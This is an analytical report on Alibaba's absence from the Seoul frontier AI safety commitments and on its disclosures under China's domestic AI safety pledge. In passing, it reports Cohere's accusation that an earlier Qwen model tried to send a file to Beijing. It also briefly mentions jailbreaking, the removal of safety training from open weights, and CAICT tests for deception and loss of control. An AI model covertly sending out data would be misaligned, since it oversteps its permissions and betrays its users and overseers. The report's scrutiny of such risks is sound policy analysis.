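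### How companies kept an earlier pledge

Companies have followed through poorly on other pledges too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) measured how well 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

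The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had less time because it signed only in July 2024. The White House pledge, like the Seoul one, had no system for monitoring companies and no penalties.

Companies did best where they had other reasons to act. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company that wants to sell a model has to describe it. Eleven scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. Some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, but customers also can't easily see this security, so they have little reason to reward it.

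The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the pledge better. If so, a pledge of this kind partly reflects what companies already do. A company without safety teams and documents has to do more work for the same publicity than one that already has them.

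These findings apply only in part to the Seoul pledge. The Seoul preamble repeats the eight White House practices, and ten of the 16 companies in the study also signed in Seoul, with an average score of about 63%. But the study did not test whether companies set risk thresholds or would withhold a dangerous model. It included no Chinese companies, and most of its companies had made their promises to their own government, whereas Alibaba would not have been doing so in Seoul. It also had no comparison group of companies that never signed, so it cannot show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour. The study is good evidence that companies face little penalty for breaking a voluntary AI pledge, but it does not explain why a company signs one.

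### What happened to Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI

Zhipu got the most publicity of the three. The UK government's May 2024 announcement quoted its chief executive, Peng Zhang, alongside Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and Inflection AI. Signing didn't protect Zhipu from the American government. On 15 January 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Zhipu and nine related companies to its Entity List, which restricts what companies can buy from the United States. In its rule (Federal Register, 2025), the department accused them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by American export rules, and officials start from a presumption of refusal. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reported that Zhipu had also received a stricter designation, which would extend the controls to more foreign-made goods,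 but Zhipu's entry in the rule does not include it.

The US Commerce Department presented the Entity List as a way to influence behaviour. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) quotes Under Secretary Alan Estevez describing "consequences" for supporting China's military and "incentives" for working with the United States. The revisions also removed three Indian nuclear organisations from the list as a reward for closer cooperation. Washington was therefore willing to reward foreign organisations for behaviour it liked, but Zhipu's promise about AI safety did not keep the company off the list.

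Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business. It promised to keep to the "highest safety standards" but did not mention the Seoul Commitments in its defence. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the decision would also damage business confidence. Zhipu still went on to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026). There is no sign that signing the Seoul Commitments helped or hindered the listing.

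Zhipu has a poor record of keeping the pledge. METR listed no framework from Zhipu, and the Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that the company had none. In November 2025, the institute had recorded Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented, but that entry may have relied on Zhipu's answers to the institute's survey.

In the institute's July 2026 grades, Zhipu, a Chinese company that signed the Seoul Commitments, scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Both received a D-. The institute called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But it gave both companies the same three recommendations, the first of which was to publish a full safety framework. Signing the Seoul Commitments is only one of the index's 37 indicators, so it could not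 have changed Zhipu's score much.

MiniMax got no comparable publicity for signing, and ten months later METR still listed no framework from it. MiniMax joined only days before the Paris deadline, so it may have expected more time. The Future of Life Institute does not grade MiniMax, so the company has avoided the bad marks that Zhipu and Mistral received.

METR also found no framework published by 01.AI, and the institute does not grade the company either. MLex notes that 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had been an executive at Google and Microsoft, so the company probably needed an introduction to foreign companies less than Zhipu did. Neither start-up is known to have gained a customer, contract or exemption from American controls by signing.

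MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the list of signatories about three weeks after the US sanctioned Zhipu, which had already signed. Unless they had agreed to sign before the sanctions, they signed knowing that a signature didn't protect a Chinese company from American restrictions.

### What was a signature worth to a Chinese company?

Signing the Seoul commitments offered a real but small reputational benefit, and Alibaba could get some of it by signing the Chinese ones. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, highlighted the voluntary commitments of the 17 Chinese companies, according to China Daily. A promotional account of the World AI Conference on Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, claims that foreign participants highly praised China's efforts to get leading AI companies to make such commitments, but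 it does not name any of those participants. Still, Alibaba could take some credit abroad for a pledge that did not require it to publish a risk threshold.

Signing did not obviously improve market access, as no government is known to have made a Seoul signature a condition for selling AI. For some Chinese companies, the most important barriers were unrelated to frontier AI safety. Huawei, for example, has been on the Entity List since 2019, as BusinessWorld notes, and nothing in Zhipu's experience suggested that signing would get Huawei removed.

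Signing did not guarantee goodwill from foreign regulators either. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments and has the highest score in the Future of Life Institute's index, but in June 2026, within days of the public release of its Fable 5 model, the American government ordered it to suspend the model, citing national security. A Chinese company could hardly expect its signature to count for more with the American government than Anthropic's did. As for Chinese regulators, Alibaba had already pleased CAICT by signing the domestic pledge.

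A say in making the rules might have been the most valuable reward for a company of Alibaba's size, but the Seoul commitments did not create a council or committee where signatories could negotiate. Much of the practical work on safety frameworks took place in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association which has published technical reports on implementing them. Signing the commitments did not make a company a member of the forum, whose members at the end of 2024 were all American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI).

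Companies also didn't have to sign the Seoul commitments to take part in international discussions about AI. The global commission on AI that the ITU helped launch in July 2026 included executives of Salesforce and Qualcomm, neither of which had signed. Chinese institutions can take part in these discussions too. That same month, CAICT used the ITU's summit in Geneva to launch an international initiative on pooling resources for testing AI models, as Tanner and colleagues report. Alibaba could probably have more influence on testing standards through CAICT than through the Seoul commitments, which nobody administers.

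### The summits turn to development

The Seoul pledge was most prestigious on the day the two governments announced it. By the Paris summit nine months later, the hosts and many of the guests were more interested in economic growth. Chinese participants told Geopolitechs they had noticed the change. Some expected the debate on AI safety to cool until scientists had stronger evidence that AI threatened human survival. Some had assumed that the United States and Europe agreed on AI safety, and were surprised when the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, criticised European-style regulation.

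Competition among governments to attract AI investment weakened the pledge in practice. When the deadline came in February 2025, no government had much interest in embarrassing a company that missed it, and a company that had never signed was even less likely to hear complaints.

The emphasis on growth continued in 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington in June that took a "pro-growth approach to AI". The G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process in the texts they adopted that month, although its reporting scheme had been updated at their ministers' meeting just weeks earlier. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

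Concern about safety persisted. The United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Governments ranked building countries' capacity to use AI first, but most other groups ranked safety first. In June, the American government set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give it up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Governments were paying attention to dangerous models again, but through new arrangements that did not depend on the Seoul list.

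This cannot explain why Alibaba was missing from the list in May 2024, when the two host governments were still giving the pledge their full attention. It better explains why Alibaba did not join after February 2025, when the company could see that the organisers gave new signatories no publicity and did nothing to those who broke their promises.

### Why the same incentives led to different choices

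The main objection to this explanation is that Zhipu signed even though it was offered the same pledge as everyone else and faced no penalty for staying out. In May 2024, it could not have known how little signing would help it in Washington. MiniMax and 01.AI signed when the rewards were even lower. Weak incentives alone therefore cannot explain why these three companies signed and Alibaba did not.

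Weak enforcement also gives companies less reason not to sign. A company that expects nobody to check can sign, enjoy the publicity and publish nothing, which is roughly what Zhipu has done. By that reasoning Alibaba should have signed too, unless signing had some disadvantage for it, or nobody asked it and it saw no point in volunteering.

Even minor drawbacks to signing would have been enough to deter Alibaba, because the benefit was small and the penalty for not signing was close to zero. Zhipu, a young company looking for customers and investors, had more use for the publicity and could accept the same drawbacks.

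Even without an order from Beijing, state influence could have deterred Alibaba from signing. Suppose its managers saw a slight chance that officials would dislike the company signing a British and South Korean pledge. If European customers had refused to buy cloud services from companies that hadn't signed, the managers would have had good reason to ask the officials and perhaps to argue for signing. With nothing to gain from signing, they could simply decide not to.

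Commercial caution could also have kept Alibaba from signing. The company may have worried that the commitments would delay a Qwen release. A serious reward would have outweighed that worry, but signing offered none.

Alibaba acts quickly when the stakes are high, as it did in suing the Pentagon. Not signing the Seoul Commitments has had no comparable consequence for the company in more than two years.

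This account also helps explain why Tencent, Baidu and Huawei stayed out. If signing was worth little to any large Chinese company, each could have had a different minor reason not to sign, and they needn't have shared a strong objection. But almost any minor reason would fit this account, which makes it hard to disprove.

A better test would be to give Alibaba more reason to sign. The British government could publicly ask it to join, or a large foreign customer could require its AI suppliers to sign. If Alibaba then signed, weak incentives were probably the main obstacle. If it gave up a valuable contract rather than sign, it must have a stronger objection, either its own or its government's. No government or customer is known to have tried this.

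## What Alibaba has disclosed about keeping the Chinese pledge

Alibaba has published a good deal about how it protects customers' data and what people may not do with Qwen, but very little about how it tests its models for danger. No known Alibaba document explains how the company keeps each of the Chinese Commitments. The evidence comes from outside reviews and from material Alibaba wrote for other purposes, such as technical reports and terms of service.

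There is reasonable evidence of what Alibaba has disclosed, less of what it has done, and almost none that it acted because of the Chinese Commitments. The company may have taken safety measures without disclosing them, or announced measures it would have taken without any pledge.

### What CAICT asked signatories to report

According to Concordia AI, CAICT gave the signatories less than three months, until 15 March 2025, to report details including how each company had structured its safety teams and which datasets it used to evaluate safety. CAICT also encouraged companies to share their methods for assessing risk, and planned to turn the answers into best practices for the industry.

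These questions were more specific than the pledge, which requires teams and testing but no particular proof of either. A full answer from Alibaba would resolve much of the uncertainty about its safety work. But the answers went to CAICT, and there is no public record of whether Alibaba sent one.

In July 2025 CAICT and the AIIA launched a website about the pledge. Concordia AI found 22 signatories listed there: the original 17, the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Moonshot, Xiaomi and Meituan had still not signed. The site also briefly summarized 43 common practices for carrying out the six commitments. CAICT had begun collecting these practices in March. Concordia AI called the summaries relatively generic and said they did not show in detail what individual companies do.

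Some of the 43 practices may well be Alibaba's, but none is known to be attributed to it. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, a review by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, cites the website only as evidence that Alibaba takes part in the pledge. Pooling the answers may have encouraged companies to be frank with CAICT, since competitors could not see who did what. It also means that outsiders can't tell whether all 22 companies follow a given practice or only a few do.

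The alliance's later follow-up has mostly concerned AI agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of AIIA commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, but it does not name the companies. After an agent program called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China and several government agencies warned about its security, the AIIA also began collecting best practices from cloud providers and testing their security. Alibaba would be an obvious company to ask because it is the largest seller of AI cloud services in China, but no response from it is public. There is also no sign of a second round of reporting on the original commitments.

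### Did companies sign the 2025 revision?

CAICT does not seem to have asked companies to sign the 2025 revision. Its announcement, republished by Secrss, describes only a joint release with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development, and a plan to work with the companies to carry out the pledge through disclosure and testing.

AI Frontiers described DeepSeek as absent from the revised pledge, but the website still listed it with the rest of the original 17 companies. The article names no other absent company, so it gives no reason to think that Alibaba had dropped out.

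Stanford CRFM lists Alibaba as a participant in the "China AI Safety and Security Commitments Framework", a name close to the title of the revised version. This is further evidence that the organisers carried Alibaba's 2024 signature over to that version. Alibaba has made no known statement about the new wording.

### What Alibaba discloses under each commitment

Stanford CRFM's review is the most detailed check of Alibaba's disclosures. It awards one point or none on each of 100 indicators, based on what the company had published about Qwen3, the flagship model it released four months after signing the Chinese Commitments. A zero means that Alibaba disclosed too little, not that it failed to act, because on many indicators a company can earn the point by admitting that it does nothing.

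For most of the safety items on which it gave Alibaba a zero, Stanford CRFM checked Qwen3's technical report and its pages on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. The Future of Life Institute covers a later period, up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven experts graded what its researchers collected. Alibaba describes its own approach on a page of its website called *Model Governance*. The company may have disclosed more elsewhere, for example in its sustainability reports, so "not found" in the table does not prove that no disclosure exists.

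| Commitment | Subject | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leadership and risk management | Safety teams | In general terms |
| | Name of the safety leader | Not found |
| | Risk baselines | Not found |
| 2. Testing before release | Safety evaluation as a stage of development | In general terms |
| | Red-teaming methods and results | Not found |
| 3. Data security | Business customers' data | In detail |
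| | Training data | In general terms |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Protection of cloud services | In general terms |
| | Penetration tests and incident plan for Qwen | Not found |
| 5. Transparency | Models' capabilities | In detail |
| | Prohibited and high-risk uses | In detail |
| | Measured risks of each model | Not found |
| 6. Frontier research | Published safety research | In detail |
| | Work against misuse in high-risk fields | In general terms |

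### Leadership and risk management

The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with a "two-layered" safety strategy, in which the company's wider security team supports a team working on the Qwen models. This is the best evidence that Alibaba has the specialised teams the first commitment requires. The institute does not say how many people are on these teams, whom they report to, or whether they can stop a release.

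Alibaba is not known to have publicly named a safety leader. The pledge requires companies to appoint one but not to name the person, so Alibaba may have done so without announcing it. Still, the fifth commitment asks companies to disclose their safety governance, and who is in charge is a basic part of that. The institute recommends that Alibaba publish its governance structure and a whistleblower policy. Stanford CRFM likewise found nothing about whistleblowers or about a body that reviews models before release.

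Alibaba does not appear to have published a risk baseline either. Stanford CRFM found no explicit risk thresholds for Qwen3, though it would have given Alibaba credit for simply stating that it used none.

The first commitment also covers open-source releases, where Alibaba's rules have a large gap. Its list of prohibited uses applies to Qwen products and services, but the licence on Qwen3's open weights, as Stanford CRFM points out, has no restrictions on use. Someone can therefore download Qwen3 and ask it for help with fraud, which Alibaba prohibits on its chatbot, without breaking the licence.

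In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, which McGuinness's *Qwen Goes to the Max* describes as the company's first safety guardrail model. A guardrail model screens users' prompts to another model and that model's answers. It can help a business keep its own chatbot safe, but it does not stop someone who downloads an open model from running it without the guardrail.

### Testing before release

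Alibaba tested Qwen3's capabilities very thoroughly. It gave the model 60 problems from two years of a mathematics competition, had it answer each one 64 times, and reported the average score. It also tested the model's regional knowledge in 44 languages. Stanford CRFM gave the company a point for publishing these evaluations when it released the model.

The same technical report gives no comparable figures on how dangerous the model is. Alibaba scored zero on all 12 of Stanford CRFM's indicators about risks, safeguards, theft of weights, stages of release and risk thresholds. The reviewers found no list of the risks that Alibaba had considered, no measured results and no outside organisation that had tested the model before release. Alibaba can run thousands of mathematics tests, so it could surely run some for weapons or cyberattacks. It either did not run them or chose not to publish the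 results.

Alibaba's governance page lists safety evaluation as a separate phase after training, which discloses in general terms that testing takes place. The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba Cloud an F for risk assessment, a category that covers the tests a company has carried out on its flagship models, not its promises. The institute praised Alibaba's openness about its models' tendency to misbehave, which suggests that the company had published something about this by mid-2026, but the grade was still an F.

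Outsiders have limited freedom to investigate what Alibaba has not disclosed. Its terms for the Qwen chatbot forbid users from probing the service for weaknesses or "jailbreaking" it (getting a model to ignore its safety training). Stanford CRFM found no exception for researchers acting in good faith and no programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Anyone can test an open Qwen model on their own computers, so these restrictions matter most for closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's services.

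### Data and infrastructure

Alibaba's disclosures about customers' data come closest to the wording of the pledge. The third commitment asks for encryption and access controls, and Alibaba describes both fairly specifically. Businesses that use Qwen through its cloud can have private network connections, control over who has access to their data, encryption and detailed logs. The company also separates its research systems from the ones that customers use. Stanford CRFM gave it a point for describing these protections.

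Users of the free chatbot get less privacy protection, because its privacy policy allows Alibaba to use "de-identified user content" to improve its models. This is compatible with the pledge, which is about preventing leaks and unauthorised access, but users have to trust Alibaba to remove identifying details properly.

The third commitment also covers attempts to corrupt training data. Alibaba's researchers say they labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of Qwen3's training data by subject, educational value, safety and other qualities. Such labels help developers filter out harmful or useless text and might catch some poisoned data. But an attacker would try to make poisoned text look ordinary, and Alibaba does not describe a method for finding it. Stanford CRFM gave no credit for Alibaba's account of its data processing because the account did not specify the methods.

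On infrastructure, Alibaba says its developer platform has defences against web attacks, unauthorised traffic and attempts to overwhelm a service with requests. A cloud company of its size almost certainly runs penetration tests and has a plan for security incidents, since its customers would expect both. But it has published no known account of either for Qwen, and the pledge does not require it to. The Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents and listed nothing similar among Alibaba's strengths.

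Stanford CRFM also found nothing on how Alibaba prevents the theft of model weights. This hardly matters for Qwen3, whose weights anyone can download, but it matters more for Qwen4-Max because Alibaba has kept that model's weights private.

### Transparency

Alibaba can show the most evidence of keeping the fifth commitment. It has published Qwen3's size, design and test scores in enough detail for others to rebuild the architecture. It also tells users what they may not use Qwen for, including child sexual exploitation, unauthorised surveillance, fraud, disinformation and promoting terrorism. It requires a qualified professional to check the model's output before anyone relies on it for a high-risk decision in medicine, law or finance.

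Alibaba says it enforces these rules through automated checks, human reviewers and reports from users. Penalties range from a warning to loss of access. It has published no known figures on how often it imposes these penalties, so it is impossible to tell whether enforcement is strict.

A list of forbidden uses arguably meets the pledge's loose standard for warning the public, but it is a poor substitute for information about risk. For example, the list bans using Qwen to promote terrorism but doesn't show how often the model would help someone who tried. The specific prohibitions on Alibaba's governance page also omit chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the general ban on causing harm would cover them.

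### Frontier research and international work

Alibaba has published research on problems well beyond ordinary product safety. In January 2025, researchers at its DAMO Academy released *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and had two copies of a strong model debate each other. They found that the weak model could use the debate to give the strong model more useful feedback in training. According to Concordia AI, the method helped most when several small models worked as a group.

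This fits the sixth commitment's promise to research safety and share the results. It is less relevant to the clause on assessing and preventing misuse in high-risk fields, which the 2025 revision added. The measures Alibaba announced with Qwen4-Max are the best evidence on that clause.

Under the seventh commitment, on international cooperation, Alibaba can point to its two employees who contributed to the World Internet Conference report by Zeng and colleagues. Wang Jian's membership of the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI should not count towards Alibaba's record. He founded Alibaba Cloud, but since 2023 he has run Zhejiang Lab, a research institution set up by a provincial government, and he joined the panel in February 2026 in a personal capacity, as all its members do.

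### The safety measures in Qwen4-Max

When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, it announced two measures against serious misuse. Stan reports that the company removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks but kept data for defensive work, such as finding and repairing software flaws. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE published by ABC Color, also describes the cyber measure as a way to limit attacks and preserve defensive functions.

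A model trained on data that leaves out certain attack techniques has to work them out for itself, whereas safety training usually teaches a model to refuse requests it may still be able to answer. Anyone with the weights can undo safety training, so it protects a closed model like Qwen4-Max better than it would protect the smaller open models Alibaba plans to base on the same technology.

Removing the attack data may achieve less than it seems to, because programmers have to find a flaw before they can repair it, just as attackers have to find it before they can exploit it. A model trained to find flaws for defenders will therefore keep some skills that are useful to attackers. Only tests could show how much skill Alibaba removed, for example by comparing Qwen4-Max with the previous flagship on the same simulated attacks.

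Press accounts describe both measures only in outline, so for now the measures count as disclosed in general terms, though Alibaba's own launch material may contain more. Alibaba published scores for coding and the cost of completing office tasks, but there are no known figures for how well Qwen4-Max resists requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Alibaba has also made no known statement linking the measures to the Chinese Commitments. They fit the revised sixth commitment well, because cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction are plainly high-risk fields. But that clause was 16 months old by then, and Alibaba had released several flagship models since it was added. Stan describes the measures as changes, which suggests that the earlier models lacked at least some of them. One of those models was Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights anyone can download. If the pledge had been the main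 reason for the measures, Alibaba would probably have started with the open model, where misuse is hardest to control.

Stan links the changes to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including Cohere's accusation in October that one of them had tried to send a file to Beijing. The timing fits, but the accusation doesn't obviously explain why Alibaba would train a model against biological weapons. EFE mentions worldwide concern about the security risks of AI, and China's regulator had raised concerns about AI in biology two months earlier. Any of these could have influenced Alibaba more than the 2024 pledge did.

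### CAICT's tests of Qwen

CAICT has also tested Qwen models itself. In July 2025 it released safety and security evaluations of 15 models, including nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. The tests assessed the safety of models that write computer code, so they provide little evidence about risks from biological weapons or loss of control.

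| CAICT's risk grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

CAICT published the two high-risk models' scores on individual tests, but most of its results are anonymous, and it did not match the grades to named models. Still, only four models were graded lower than medium risk, so at least five of the nine Qwen models were graded medium or high. At least seven of the nine were not high-risk, since only two models were. If the two high-risk grades had been assigned at random, there would be an 86% chance that at least one went to a Qwen model. The real probability could be quite different, because models from the same company tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

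CAICT sometimes names the developers whose models it tests. In a joint test with Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, it reported that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved sensitive categories of content. In the same research report, it wrote that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful output three times as often when testers tried to provoke it, but it did not name the developer.

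A test by CAICT, the pledge's sponsor, is no substitute for disclosure by Alibaba. The second commitment covers a company's own tests before release. CAICT could have tested an open Qwen model after its release without Alibaba's help, so the results don't show that Alibaba did its own testing. Under the fifth commitment, the company itself tells the public about a model's limits and risks. A table that hides which model is high-risk gives no useful information to a customer choosing a Qwen model to write software.

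The sponsor, CAICT, may also have its own reason to keep grades anonymous. ChinAI attributes CAICT's regular updates partly to its work with the AIIA, which gets companies to take part, and publishing a bad grade under a company's name might make the next round harder to organise. Anonymity is a reasonable way to secure cooperation if the aim is to learn about the industry as a whole, but it removes most of the public pressure on any one company. Alibaba could easily address this by publishing its own grades, assuming CAICT has shared them, but it is not known to have done so.

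Better evidence may come from CAICT's newer tests. Concordia AI reports that in February 2026 the institute added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. In March it was inviting companies to register models for evaluation in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. But the categories announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. The first results of 2026, for agents that run on users' own devices, showed low rates of harmful content, but many of the systems could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. There is no known certificate or named result for a Qwen model.

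### Did the pledge change what Alibaba does?

Several of the measures have a better explanation than the pledge. The DAMO Academy paper appeared within weeks of Alibaba's signature, so the research almost certainly began before Alibaba signed. Alibaba offers its business customers help in complying with European data protection law and American rules on health records, which would be reason enough to encrypt data and restrict access to it. Its ban on using Qwen to infer people's emotions at work or in education closely follows a prohibition in the EU's AI Act, and the Chinese pledge has no such clause.

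Chinese law already required part of what Alibaba promised in the second and third commitments. Before Alibaba signed, the security reviews for generative AI services included some checks on training data and models' answers, which were a condition of doing business in China. These checks are largely about whether a model produces forbidden content, so a model could pass them without anyone testing whether it can help with a weapon.

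The Future of Life Institute likewise thinks Alibaba's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" rather than independent leadership on safety. Its judgement deserves some weight because its panel reviewed evidence on nine companies. But the institute repeats the sentence for Zhipu and DeepSeek, so it looks more like a general view of Chinese developers than a finding about why Alibaba took any particular step.

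Red-teaming would be a better test of the pledge's influence. The second commitment requires it, but Chinese regulation may not. ChinAI cites an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who studies AI governance, explains that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. If Alibaba had begun publishing red-teaming results after December 2024, the pledge might explain the change, since the law would not. However, red-teaming is one of the areas in which Alibaba has disclosed least.

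Alibaba's releases before and after signing also give little evidence that the pledge made a difference. Qwen3, the first major Qwen generation after Alibaba signed, came without published risk tests. Alibaba also became less open in one respect. For Qwen2, released before the pledge, it had disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with the training data, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. Stanford CRFM found no such disclosure for Qwen3.

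DeepSeek signed the same pledge on the same day as Alibaba, but it scored 0.47 in the Future of Life Institute's index while Alibaba scored 0.87. Signing evidently does not bring companies up to a common standard. It would be better to compare Alibaba with companies that never signed, but the institute does not grade Moonshot, the most obvious one.

The action most likely to have resulted from the pledge is an unpublished reply to CAICT's request in March 2025. If Alibaba did reply, someone there had to describe how its safety teams worked and which datasets they used, and may have noticed gaps while doing so. If Alibaba published the reply, with the date each team and test began, readers could tell which measures were already in place in December 2024 and which came later.
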